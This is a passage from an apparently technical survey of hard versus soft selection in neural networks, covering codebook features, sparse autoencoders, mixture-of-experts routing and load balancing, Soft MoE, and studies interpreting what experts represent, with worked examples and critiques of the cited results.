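When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active feedforward codes with those for another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state's successors. Replacing them in only one layer had much less effect, so a code in one layer did not control the state by itself.

However, the network in these tests had one active code per codebook, and only 63.65% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.77% for the original network. Allowing 128 active codes raised this to 95.82%, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder to interpret.

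Codes also became less specific in later layers, where different states often shared a code. These states tended to have similar successors. This makes sense for a network trained to predict, because distinguishing states that lead to the same predictions does little to reduce its error.

In the language models, some codes responded to names beginning with B, to months, or to years in the 2000s. Tamkin and colleagues wrote text-matching rules for a set of such codes and found that the codes' average precision was over 30% higher than that of the best neurons. The comparison favours the codes, because they selected codes that already looked interpretable and wrote the rules to fit them, although they searched all the neurons for each comparison. Some codes therefore match a pattern much more precisely than any neuron does, but the test did not measure how interpretable a typical code is. Other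 codes had no discernible pattern, and one code for fighting responded to "the" but not to the word "quarrel" next to it.

Many codes were never active. In the state network, no codebook used more than 3,071 of its 10,000 codes, and one used only 11. Starting with fewer codes reduced accuracy, so the spare codes seem to have helped training, as spare experts can in a mixture-of-experts model.

#### Steering by code

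To steer the large model, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active throughout texts on a given topic and switched them on at every token. They replaced either one or all eight of the active codes in a codebook with the topic code. The table shows how many of the generated texts mentioned the topic.

| Topic | No steering (%) | One code per codebook (%) | All codes in a codebook (%) |
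|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

These edits used 4 to 18 topic codes at once. In the small model, replacing one code per codebook raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%. Mentions were counted using a word list, which for video games contained only "game". The codes clearly influence the topic, but the figures don't measure the quality of the text, which was often incoherent in the small model.

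#### Codes for a frozen model

Fine-tuning with codebooks produces a new network, and studying it may not explain the original. But accuracy was much lower when codebooks were added to a frozen model. In tests on the large model, accuracy was about 46% when the model and codebooks were trained together, 31.22% when only the codebooks were trained, and 28.35% when the codebooks were trained only to reconstruct the activations. Much of the success of codebook features therefore came from the model adapting to the hard choice.

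Later work uses codebooks to describe a model's hidden states without making its computation pass through the codes. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) assigns the hidden states of a frozen language model to codes and interprets each code by the tokens that share it. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) found that its codes distinguished uses of the same word. In film reviews, "entertainment" was assigned one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Of the tokens with the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and 97% of those with the second came from positive reviews. Codes like these may represent the review's sentiment more than the word's meaning.

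### Sparse autoencoders: which features are on, and how strongly

A sparse autoencoder also leaves the model unchanged. It rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Unlike a code, an active feature has a strength. The autoencoder computes scores u from x, turns them into strengths f, and reconstructs the activation:

u = Ax + b,  f = act(u),  x̂ = Df + c

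Each column of D is a feature direction with length 1. The three main designs differ in the function "act" and in the loss.

L1: fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ), with loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

top-k: fᵢ = uᵢ for the k largest scores and 0 for the rest, with loss ‖x − x̂‖²

JumpReLU: fᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ and 0 otherwise, with loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The L1 penalty changes smoothly with the strengths, so ordinary gradient descent can switch a feature off gradually. But it also shrinks the features that stay on. If a feature's true strength is a and its direction is at right angles to the others, the autoencoder minimises (a − f)² + λf. The minimum is at

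f = a − λ/2

or at 0 if this is negative. Every active feature therefore comes out too weak by λ/2. A penalty on the number of active features has no such effect. Keeping a feature at full strength removes an error of a² and costs λ, so it pays to keep the feature whenever a exceeds √λ.

The table gives a worked example for two activations with four features each. It uses λ = 1 for L1, k = 2 for top-k, and a threshold of 0.5 for JumpReLU, which corresponds to λ = 0.25.

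| Design | Strengths, first activation | Squared error | Strengths, second activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 | – | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.1 | – |
| L1 | 2.5, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.76 |
| Top-k | 3, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 2, 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.01 |
| JumpReLU | 3, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 2, 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.01 |

For the first activation, all three designs select the same features, and the L1 design's larger error comes entirely from shrinkage. The second activation has three strong features, and top-k has to drop one because k is the same for every input. JumpReLU can vary the number of features, but its thresholds get zero gradient, as is usual for hard choices, so training them needs a straight-through estimator that treats the step at the threshold as a steep slope.

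L1 autoencoders can set features to exactly zero, because they use the function max(0, u), but many small positive values can remain. Tamkin and colleagues argue that the network could "smuggle" information through weak features, because the L1 penalty doesn't force them to exactly zero. They therefore describe the sparsity as only soft, which overstates how much it differs from the sparsity of codebooks. Top-k and JumpReLU remove most of the small positive values.

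None of the three makes the strength of an active feature discrete. Tamkin and colleagues show how a later layer could use differences in strength. For a feature with strength x, the largest of x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 is the first when x is below 1, the second between 1 and 2, and the third above 2. One feature could therefore signal three different things, no matter how sharp the cutoff between off and on. A code with a fixed length can't do this, but it also can't express degrees, such as how positive a review is, without further codes.

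The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders had been scaled to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. It also lists the known failures. Some features never activate, like dead codes in a codebook. Others duplicate each other or split one concept into several narrower ones. Retraining from a different random start can produce different features, which makes it doubtful that either set is the one the model itself uses.

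Another failure on their list, absorption, follows from sparsity itself. Suppose that the activation for "dog" contains an "animal" part and a "dog" part at right angles, each with strength 1. With λ = 1, two separate features give a penalty of 2, whether the penalty is L1 or a count of active features. A single feature in the combined direction has strength 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41 under L1 and 1 under the count. With top-k, using the single feature frees a place for another one. All three designs therefore favour a "dog" feature that absorbs the "animal" part, which leaves an "animal" feature that is active for cats and horses but not for dogs. Someone who labelled it "animals" would mispredict when it is active. A harder choice does not prevent absorption, because the combined feature is the sparser description.

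Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are good enough to catch the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Why discrete units can rule out mixtures

Sparsity alone doesn't make features correspond to the factors behind the data. The 2026 theorem by Gutheil and colleagues gives conditions under which a winner-take-all bottleneck, in which exactly one unit per group is active, must recover those factors.

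Let z be the true factors, written as groups of zeros with a single 1 for the current category, and let ẑ be the bottleneck's output in the same format. For each task, the log-odds of the correct answer are a weighted sum of the entries of z, so the log-odds for all tasks together are Wz. The network computes its own log-odds from the bottleneck as Vẑ. The proof has three steps:

1. If the network predicts the probabilities for all tasks perfectly, then Vẑ = Wz for every combination of categories.
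2. If the tasks are different enough for W to have full rank, this equation can be solved for z, which makes z a linear function of ẑ.
3. Both z and ẑ have exactly one 1 per group and take every possible combination. The only linear maps between two such sets reorder the groups and the units within them. Each group therefore represents one factor, and each unit one category.

A small example shows why the third step holds. Each fruit is red or green and round or long, and the bottleneck has two groups of two units. There are 24 ways to match the four kinds of fruit with the bottleneck's four states. In one of them, the first group represents colour and the second shows whether the fruit is either red and round or green and long. This loses no information, but shape then depends on both groups in a way that no weighted sum can compute. Only eight of the 24 ways allow a linear readout of both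 colour and shape, and in all eight, one group represents colour and the other shape.

Continuous units don't have this protection. A linear layer can recover roundness and redness from units that hold their sum and difference, so a network can solve the tasks while the factors are still mixed. *Disentangling Representations in RNNs through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a related result for continuous factors. Gutheil and colleagues explain that this result guarantees that the factors are linearly readable, but not that each one has its own units.

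*Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (Friede, Reimers and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar geometric argument about variational autoencoders. The standard version pushes its codes towards a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. This curve looks the same after any rotation, so it doesn't favour separate factors over rotated mixtures of them. Friede and colleagues replaced the bell curve with categorical variables, which lie on a grid, and most rotations move the grid's points off it. They found that the representations became more disentangled. The grid makes separate factors more likely but, unlike the theorem, doesn't guarantee them.

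The theorem's conditions are demanding. The input must preserve all the factors, every factor must have the same number of categories, and the bottleneck must have matching groups. The network must also make no errors on any combination, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will achieve this. Full rank requires at least as many tasks as there are categories in total, or 25 for five factors with five categories each. In practice 20 tasks were enough, possibly because the fifth category of each factor follows from the other four, leaving only 20 independent quantities.

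Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Gutheil and colleagues also used images of simple shapes with four factors: three shapes, eight horizontal positions, eight vertical positions and ten colours. The bottleneck had four groups of ten units, more than most factors needed. With 50 tasks, three of five runs recovered all 29 categories, and the other two recovered 26 and 28. An L1 penalty on the final layer's weights discouraged the network from spreading one category over several units. Without it, the factors were less clearly separated.

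In another test, they added five irrelevant factors that changed the input but not the tasks, and all five runs still recovered the relevant factors. However, a factor that doesn't affect any task need not get its own group. For the same reason, the codebook network of Tamkin and colleagues could merge states with similar successors.

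## Mixture-of-experts language models: how a hard choice is trained at scale

The largest networks that use hard selection are language models, which use it mainly to save computation. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that most of the leading open language models of 2026 are mixtures of experts. These models have many more parameters than they use on any one token (a word or part of a word). One model in the paper has about 60 billion parameters but uses about one billion per token, because its gate selects 8 of 768 experts. Soft selection would run all 768, which would multiply the experts' computation by 96.

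### Top-k routing in a transformer layer

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention layers with feedforward layers. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of the feedforward layers with a gate and a set of feedforward networks, the experts. For each token, such a layer works as follows:

1. The gate computes a score zᵢ for each expert from the token's vector x, as the inner product of x with a learned vector for that expert.
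2. A softmax turns the scores into weights. Some models apply a sigmoid to each score instead.
3. The gate keeps the k experts with the largest weights and usually rescales these weights to add to one.
4. The layer runs only those k experts and adds up their outputs:

y = Σᵢ wᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

Many models also have shared experts, which run on every token. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* argues that shared experts can learn what all inputs have in common, so the other experts only need to learn the differences.

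Top-k routing makes a hard choice of which experts run but combines their outputs with soft weights, so the result can still be a compromise among the selected experts.

### What one token trains

For a given token, the selected experts learn in proportion to their weights, the shared experts always learn, and the other experts get no gradient. If the softmax weights are rescaled, the gate's vectors for those other experts get no gradient either.

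The three components from the opening example can serve as experts. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, their outputs are 4, 2 and 0, and the correct answer is 0. With k = 2, the first two experts run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the combined output is 3.46. The derivatives of this output with respect to their scores are +0.39 and −0.39, so training lowers the first score and raises the second. The third expert has the correct answer, but its score doesn't change, so it will run only if one of the other two scores falls below its own. The gate therefore learns which of the selected experts is better, but not whether an expert that didn't run would have been better than both.

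Some models skip the rescaling and use the original softmax weights, here 0.67 and 0.24. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines the layer this way. Even a gate with k = 1 can then learn, because the chosen expert's weight is no longer fixed at 1. The scores of the dropped experts also get a gradient, since raising one of them lowers the other weights. But the derivative of the output with respect to dropped expert j's score is −wⱼy, whatever that expert would have output. Soft selection would give the same derivative if the expert's output were zero.

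### Why early winners keep winning

As in smaller mixtures, experts with an early lead attract more and more tokens, which can end in collapse. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) points out that uneven routing also slows computation in large models. Developers spread the experts over many processors, so if one expert gets most of the tokens, the other processors have to wait for the one running it.

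A gate can favour a few experts before they have become any better than the rest. Hernanz splits each score into two parts:

zᵢ = rᵢ·c + rᵢ·(x − c)

Here rᵢ is the gate's vector for expert i, and c is the average of all token vectors in the batch. The first part is the same for every token. If the token vectors all point in a similar direction, c is long, and this part can decide the ranking for most tokens.

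Hernanz observed this in small language models trained with Muon, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into parameter updates) that many recent models use. In the first mixture-of-experts layer of the smaller model, the average cosine similarity between token vectors was about 0.4, compared with 0.07 under the older optimiser AdamW. Early in training, the most-used expert in that layer received four to seven times an equal share of the tokens. Subtracting c from the gate's input removed this overload in runs of 3,000 steps and changed the loss by less than 0.003. The models had at most 108 million active parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

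### The load-balancing loss

The standard remedy adds a second loss to the main one:

L = αN Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that the gate sends to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the gate gives to expert i, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a gate with k = 1 sends 80% of tokens to the first of two experts and gives it an average probability of 0.7. Without α, the loss is 2 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 1.24. An even split would give 1, and sending every token to one expert with probability 1 would give 2.

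The share fᵢ comes from counting hard choices, so it has no useful gradient, and training treats it as a constant. The gradient passes through Pᵢ. For a token with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the derivative with respect to the first score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.25, and with respect to the second it is −0.25 (both multiplied by α and divided by the number of tokens). Training therefore lowers the first score and raises the second, even for tokens that the second expert did not process. When each expert receives half of the tokens, the derivatives are zero for any probabilities.

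A large α evens out the load but can interfere with the main task. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) says this happens when the balancing gradients conflict with specialisation.

### Which tokens should balance out?

Experts can specialise perfectly even when the gate gives them all the same average probability. If half of the tokens are code and half are prose, the gate can send all the code to one expert and all the prose to another, and both averages will be 0.5. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) argues that balancing inherently works against specialisation, but the related loss it uses, Σᵢ Pᵢ², is lowest when the averages are equal, as they are in this example.

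The balancing loss causes problems when its average covers only one kind of text. Developers split each training batch into micro-batches that different processors handle, and a micro-batch often contains just a few sequences from a single domain. Qiu and colleagues point out that common training software computes the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch. In the example, a micro-batch of only code or only prose would give a loss of 2, the same as complete collapse, whereas the loss computed over both together would be 1.

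Qiu and colleagues therefore shared the counts fᵢ between processors, so that the loss balances the experts over many more sequences. They tested this in a model with 3.4 billion parameters, 0.6 billion of them active per token. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The bias method, an alternative to the balancing loss, adjusts the gate's scores directly.

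| Balancing method | Sequences counted together | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63 | 13.57 |
| Loss | 32 | 8.062 | 42.08 | 15.01 |
| Loss | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48 | 15.31 |
| Bias | 4 | 8.521 | 41.30 | 12.43 |
| Bias | 512 | 8.080 | 42.74 | 14.18 |

Larger models also improved. In one with 15 billion parameters, increasing the number of sequences from 16 to 512 lowered perplexity from 5.778 to 5.603 and raised the GSM8K score from 48.07% to 54.28%.

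The improvement came mainly from counting tokens from a wider variety of domains, rather than from the lower noise of a larger count. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing fᵢ from a random sample of the whole batch's tokens, no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full count.

Balancing over the whole batch also made the experts more specialised by domain. Many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics. With micro-batch balancing, no expert exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, and nearly all had the same frequency on English literature. The lack of domain specialisation in some earlier reports may therefore be a side effect of how developers computed the balancing loss.

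### Balancing without a loss

Most recent open models use a method from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). Each expert has a bias bᵢ, and the gate selects the k experts with the largest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the expert's score after the sigmoid. After every training step, the bias changes by a fixed amount u:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u if expert i received less than its fair share, and bᵢ − u if it received more

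The bias affects only which experts run. The weights for combining their outputs still come from sᵢ, and no balancing gradient interferes with the main loss.

If one expert's score is 0.1 higher than another's for every token, their biases have to move about 0.1 apart before the two receive equal loads. With the usual u of 0.001, the gap between the biases grows by at most 0.002 per step, so this takes at least 50 steps. In Hernanz's Muon runs it took hundreds of steps, while the first layer stayed overloaded.

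*Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) says that the bias method gives experts the most freedom to specialise, because it keeps load balancing out of the gradient. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that this freedom also depends on how many sequences the counts come from. When the counts came from only four sequences, the bias method did worse than the balancing loss. Like a loss, a bias can force an even split within a domain.

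Current models differ in whether they use a bias, a balancing loss or both. According to Hernanz, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 use both, MiMo-V2.6 uses only a bias, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses only the loss. Kimi K3 computes its biases directly from the previous batch's scores, because adjusting them in fixed steps adapts slowly or oscillates.

None of these methods has fully solved the problem, especially in the earliest layers. In the language model Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was trained with both a bias and a loss, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times its fair share of tokens early in training and about 12 times later. In the median layer, the busiest expert's load stayed near 1.2 times its fair share. In MiMo-V2.6, the gate was frozen during reinforcement learning after one expert reached 16 times its fair share. DeepSeek-V4 uses a hash function instead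 of a learned choice to assign tokens to experts in its first three mixture-of-experts layers.

Balanced loads don't guarantee useful experts either. In the 60-billion-parameter model with 768 experts, which used the bias method, the experts in the lowest layers received little gradient when trained with AdamW. Their weights shrank until switching them off barely changed the model. In preliminary runs of another model, Sigma-MoE-Tiny, the biases in the lower layers grew until they determined the routing. When this happens, an expert may run because it has been underused rather than because it suits the token.

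### Soft MoE: blending the tokens

Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, removed the hard choice without running every expert on every token. In their design, Soft MoE, each expert processes one or more slots, and each slot holds a weighted average of all the tokens. With a score zₜₛ for every token t and slot s, the layer uses two softmaxes:

slot input: x̃ₛ = Σₜ Dₜₛxₜ, where Dₜₛ = exp(zₜₛ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤₛ)

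token output: yₜ = Σₛ Cₜₛỹₛ, where Cₜₛ = exp(zₜₛ) / Σᵣ exp(zₜᵣ)

Here ỹₛ is the expert's output for slot s. The dispatch weights D sum to one over the tokens, and the combine weights C sum to one over the slots.

Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and two experts with one slot each. A has scores of 2 and 1 for the two slots, and B has scores of 0 and 1. The first expert receives 0.88A + 0.12B, and the second receives an equal mix of A and B. The output for A is 0.73 of the first expert's result plus 0.27 of the second's, and the output for B reverses these weights.

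Ordinary gradient descent trains all of this, and no expert goes unused because every slot is always full. Computation depends mainly on the number of slots, so adding experts increases it only slightly. Soft selection therefore doesn't always require much more computation. One image model had over 40 times as many parameters as its ordinary counterpart but took only 2% longer to run.

Puigcerver and colleagues compared Soft MoE with hard routing on image classification, where the tokens are patches of an image. All models in the table are the same size (B/16) and were trained for 300,000 steps. The first accuracy is on JFT, a private collection of over four billion images. The second is on ImageNet, measured after training a new final layer on ten images per class.

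| Model | JFT (%) | ImageNet (%) | Training computation (exaFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 52.0 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| Each token picks one of 64 experts | 54.0 | 74.8 | 73.2 |
| Each token picks two of 64 experts | 54.8 | 76.0 | 161.5 |
| Each of 32 experts picks its tokens | 54.6 | 75.6 | 102.9 |
| Soft MoE, 128 experts | 55.3 | 77.0 | 59.0 |

Soft MoE was the most accurate and needed the least computation. It also had the most experts, and so the most parameters, but this is part of its advantage, since the hard methods stopped improving beyond a modest number of experts.

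Learned mixing accounts for less than half of Soft MoE's accuracy gain on ImageNet. In a smaller model with 256 experts, Soft MoE reached 74.8%, compared with 62.3% for a network without experts. Accuracy was 69.1% when each expert processed the token at one fixed position in the image.

Another fully differentiable method is to average the experts' parameters and run the single merged network. Puigcerver and colleagues point out that this can take more computation, because every input needs its own average of all the experts' parameters.

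#### Why language models don't use it

Soft MoE doesn't suit models that write text from left to right. Each slot mixes all the tokens, including later ones, so when a model is learning to predict the next word, that word could already be in its input. Masks could hide later tokens, as in attention, but Puigcerver and colleagues, who left this problem open, warn that the positions of tokens and slots must not become linked, because an expert might then train mainly on certain positions.

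#### What the experts in Soft MoE do

Puigcerver and colleagues found that slots generally mix many tokens. In the last two layers of their largest type of model, each slot was close to a plain average of the whole image, so all experts received nearly the same input. The combine weights there were still uneven, so the experts weren't interchangeable. In earlier layers the mixing was more selective, and in a smaller model a few slots drew 90% of their weight from 20 to 25 of the 196 patches. Puigcerver and colleagues also show pictures of slots focusing on different parts of an image, but they picked these slots by hand.

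In *Beyond Parameter Count*, Chung, Malik and colleagues (2024) looked for specialisation in a different sense, asking whether a small subset of the experts is enough to classify a given image. They trained networks with 4, 8 and 16 experts on handwritten digits, keeping the total number of parameters constant, and then switched off three quarters of the experts.

| Experts kept | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 16 |
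|---|---|---|---|
| Best subset for each image (%) | 94.69 | 99.90 | 100.00 |
| Random subset (%) | 46.57 | 51.95 | 58.94 |

Chung and colleagues take the first row as evidence that the experts specialise. But the search for the best subset used the correct label, and it counted an image as a success if any subset got it right. Four experts that are each right 46.57% of the time would give a success rate of about 92% if their errors were simply independent. With 16 experts there are 1,820 subsets to try. Chung and colleagues could also choose useful subsets without knowing the label, and this worked better with more experts, which is better evidence of specialisation.

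Blending tokens can also lose information. A Soft MoE layer with one expert provably can't approximate the overall size of its input (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), however powerful that expert is. The proof assumes that later layers see only the layer's output, but real networks usually pass the input along too.

### When soft and hard routing give different results

Two theoretical papers from 2026 compare soft and hard routing while setting aside the difficulty of training. Rastegar shows that at low temperature T, the two differ only near a boundary between experts, so the difference between their losses depends on how many inputs lie there. If the share of inputs whose two highest scores differ by less than t is at most proportional to tᵃ, the difference in loss is at most proportional to Tᵃ.

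Rastegar works out the case of two experts whose score difference is normally distributed. At a temperature of 0.1, neither expert gets more than 90% of the weight if their scores differ by less than 0.22. This happens for about 17% of inputs when the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, for 1.8% when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 10, and for 0.2% when the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1. A soft gate can therefore be nearly hard for one set of inputs but not for another at the same temperature.

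*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* compares how well top-1 and soft gates predict. Top-1 routing predicts better when each region of the input space has one dominant expert and the boundaries between regions are straight. A soft gate can't reproduce such a division exactly because it always gives the other experts some weight.

Blending is better where the best local predictor is a mixture. The paper proves that if the best two-expert blend in each region outperforms choosing the best single expert for each input, top-1 routing can't match it, however well its gate is trained.

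Blending helps here because the errors of different experts cancel, which is also why it allows hedging. The theory takes the experts as given, but joint training can produce experts that are accurate only in combination. Blending will then look necessary even if the task could have been divided among separate specialists.

Many current language models activate two or more experts per token, so they can blend the outputs of those experts. They leave out the rest because running every expert for every token would take too much computation, whether or not a full blend would predict better.

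## What the experts in language models represent

Hard routing saves computation in language models and may also make them easier to interpret, because an expert that runs on only some of the tokens could specialize in one job that a person can name. Whether this happens depends on what the neurons inside an expert respond to and which tokens the gate sends there, and researchers disagree about both.

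### Superposition in a toy mixture

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) added experts to the toy model that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. The network compresses 20 features, each present in 10% of the inputs, into a few dimensions and then reconstructs them. One version was a dense model, which has no experts and uses all its parameters on every input. It had six hidden dimensions. The other version was a mixture of three experts with two hidden dimensions each, and its gate chose one expert per input.

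If W is the matrix that compresses the input x, the reconstruction is

x̂ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

The entry of WᵀW for a pair of features measures how much one leaks into the reconstruction of the other. Any feature in the dense model can leak into any other, but each expert in the mixture has its own W, so features in different experts can't interfere. The dense model stored ten features, so 45 pairs could interfere. The mixture stored eight, and if the experts divided them 3, 3 and 2, only seven pairs could. But three features don't fit into two dimensions without overlapping, so some superposition remained inside the experts.

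Chaudhari and colleagues also compared models with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. They measured how many features each model stored per dimension, and a value above one means superposition. The dense model stored the most per dimension, and the number fell as the 20 dimensions were split among 4, 10 and 20 experts. The mixtures' reconstruction loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the dense model's, although the gap shrank with more experts. A likely reason is that a mixture uses only four or five of its 20 dimensions on any input. If two features occur together and the gate doesn't select the expert that stores one of them, that feature is lost.

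The trend in superposition is somewhat uncertain because the measure may wrongly divide by k, the number of active experts. It multiplies each expert's value by a figure for how much the gate uses that expert, adds up the results and divides by k. The paper describes these usage figures both as probabilities of use, which add up to k, and as average gate weights, which add up to one. If they are gate weights, dividing by k makes the values for 10 experts (k = 2) and 20 experts (k = 5) too low by factors of two and five.

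Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if it has little superposition, even if it doesn't align with a single neuron. Their results concern interference between features, not whether a person could interpret individual neurons. In a test with 1,000 experts from 100 mixtures, 461 experts had no monosemantic features even by this definition, 387 had one and 152 had more than one. The toy model's features were independent of each other, so it can't show whether real experts group related features.

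Removing superposition completely could take an enormous number of experts. Chaudhari and colleagues describe a construction that gives every possible combination of active features its own expert. This takes 190 experts for 20 features with at most two active at once, and about 10²³ experts for 1,000 features with at most ten active.

### Looking for clean neurons inside experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked in real language models for neurons that detect a single concept. They compared six dense models with six mixtures of experts on 58 concepts, most of which concern the form of the text, such as verbs, capital letters, LaTeX subscripts and function calls in code. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it. They then trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone, for values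 of k from 1 to 64.

The classifier should do well at k = 1 if one neuron represents the concept, but it needs a larger k if the concept is spread over many neurons. Herbst and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found).

Experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while dense models needed more. The difference was larger for mixtures with sparser routing. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8. OLMoE-1B-7B also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B. Both have about seven billion parameters, but the mixture uses only about one billion per token, so its higher score isn't simply due to having more parameters.

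However, the design favours the experts. Each expert's classifiers used only tokens that the gate had sent to that expert, so the gate had already done some of the sorting. Herbst and colleagues balanced the classes before filtering the tokens in this way, but the filtering can unbalance them again. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are verbs, a classifier that always predicts "verb" has an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron.

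Herbst and colleagues also reported only the best layer for each concept and, in a mixture of experts, only the best expert in that layer. OLMo-7B has 32 layers to choose from, while OLMoE has 1,024 experts across 16 layers. OLMoE sends each token to 8 of 64 experts, so an average expert receives about 625 of the 5,000 tokens collected for a concept, and about 156 of these are used for testing. If every classifier were really 80% accurate, the best of 1,024 results on 156 test tokens would be about 90% by luck, compared with about 82% for the best of 32 results on 1,250 test tokens. This bias applies if Herbst and colleagues used the test scores to select the best expert. It could also explain part of the trend with sparser routing, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts and Mixtral-8x7B has 256.

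These advantages exist at every k, so they don't fully explain why the gap was widest with one neuron, although any gap must be small once all scores are close to 1. The results are good evidence that a mixture usually has at least one clean neuron for a concept of this kind, but weaker evidence about a typical neuron in a typical expert.

### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe each expert in one sentence. For each expert, they collected the 40 text snippets in which it had the most impact, measured by the gate's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A language model wrote a label based on 20 of them. Another model then used the label to tell ten of the remaining snippets from ten that belonged to other experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

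Many of the labels are very specific. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues the names of chemicals, and a third completes the rules of role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, not in broad subjects such as biology.

To support this, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was greatest with 5,000 clusters. But merging clusters can never increase this measure, so finer clusters would tend to give higher values even for experts that specialize in broad subjects.

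They also wrote prompts to match the labels of 30 experts in OLMoE. The matching expert usually ran and was often the largest contributor in its layer to the expected word. Since OLMoE runs an eighth of its experts on each token, this is well above chance. The control prompts, written for other experts, add little evidence, because the expert was inactive on 80% of them and would be inactive on about 88% by chance.

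Some labels failed because they were too narrow. One expert was labelled as predicting verbs of achievement, probably because the snippets included words such as "defeat" and "prevail". But it also responded to contexts for ordinary verbs such as "call" and "raise", and the label's F1 was only 0.18.

### What makes the gate choose an expert

Text covers far more narrow subjects than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) asked whether these subjects are related, such as anatomy and diseases, or unrelated. They call the unrelated case superposed specialisation, by analogy with neurons that store several features.

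They used sparse autoencoders to break token vectors into features and found the 20 features that best predict when the gate selects each expert. A language model described the features, and Lasy and colleagues sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covers one coherent domain, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. Twenty random features would occupy an average of

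50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters

In the deepest layers tested, the features covered an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. They were therefore more closely related than chance would predict, but still spread across many clusters.

One cluster is probably too strict a standard for a coherent expert. Both models run an eighth of their experts on each token, so an average expert processes an eighth of all tokens. If every token belonged to one of 50 equally common clusters, an average expert would have to cover about six. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert, so when several experts share a subject, its features are split among them, and unrelated features may fill the remaining places. The result still suggests that experts mix subjects, but less strongly than a comparison with one cluster implies.

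Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might favour such mixtures. The first is that features in the same expert interfere little if they are rarely active together. One expert in their study responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to spices and herbs, two subjects that seldom appear in the same text.

The other reason is load balancing, because a balancing loss that covers only a few sequences can spread each domain over all the experts, as Qiu and colleagues found. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE was trained on large batches of four million tokens, which seems to weaken this explanation. But the loss may have covered only a small part of each batch at a time.

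#### How well can a description predict the gate?

Lasy and colleagues then used 45 features per expert to write longer descriptions that could list several unrelated subjects. A language model used each description to predict whether the expert was active in each of 100 new passages. The expert was active in 15 of them. The table gives the average F1.

| Description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
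|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp did best on both models, but its descriptions are far from complete. On gpt-oss-20b, with one of the two sets of autoencoders, its precision was 0.47, meaning that fewer than half of the passages that matched a description activated the expert. Its recall was 0.64, so the description missed about a third of the passages that activated the expert.

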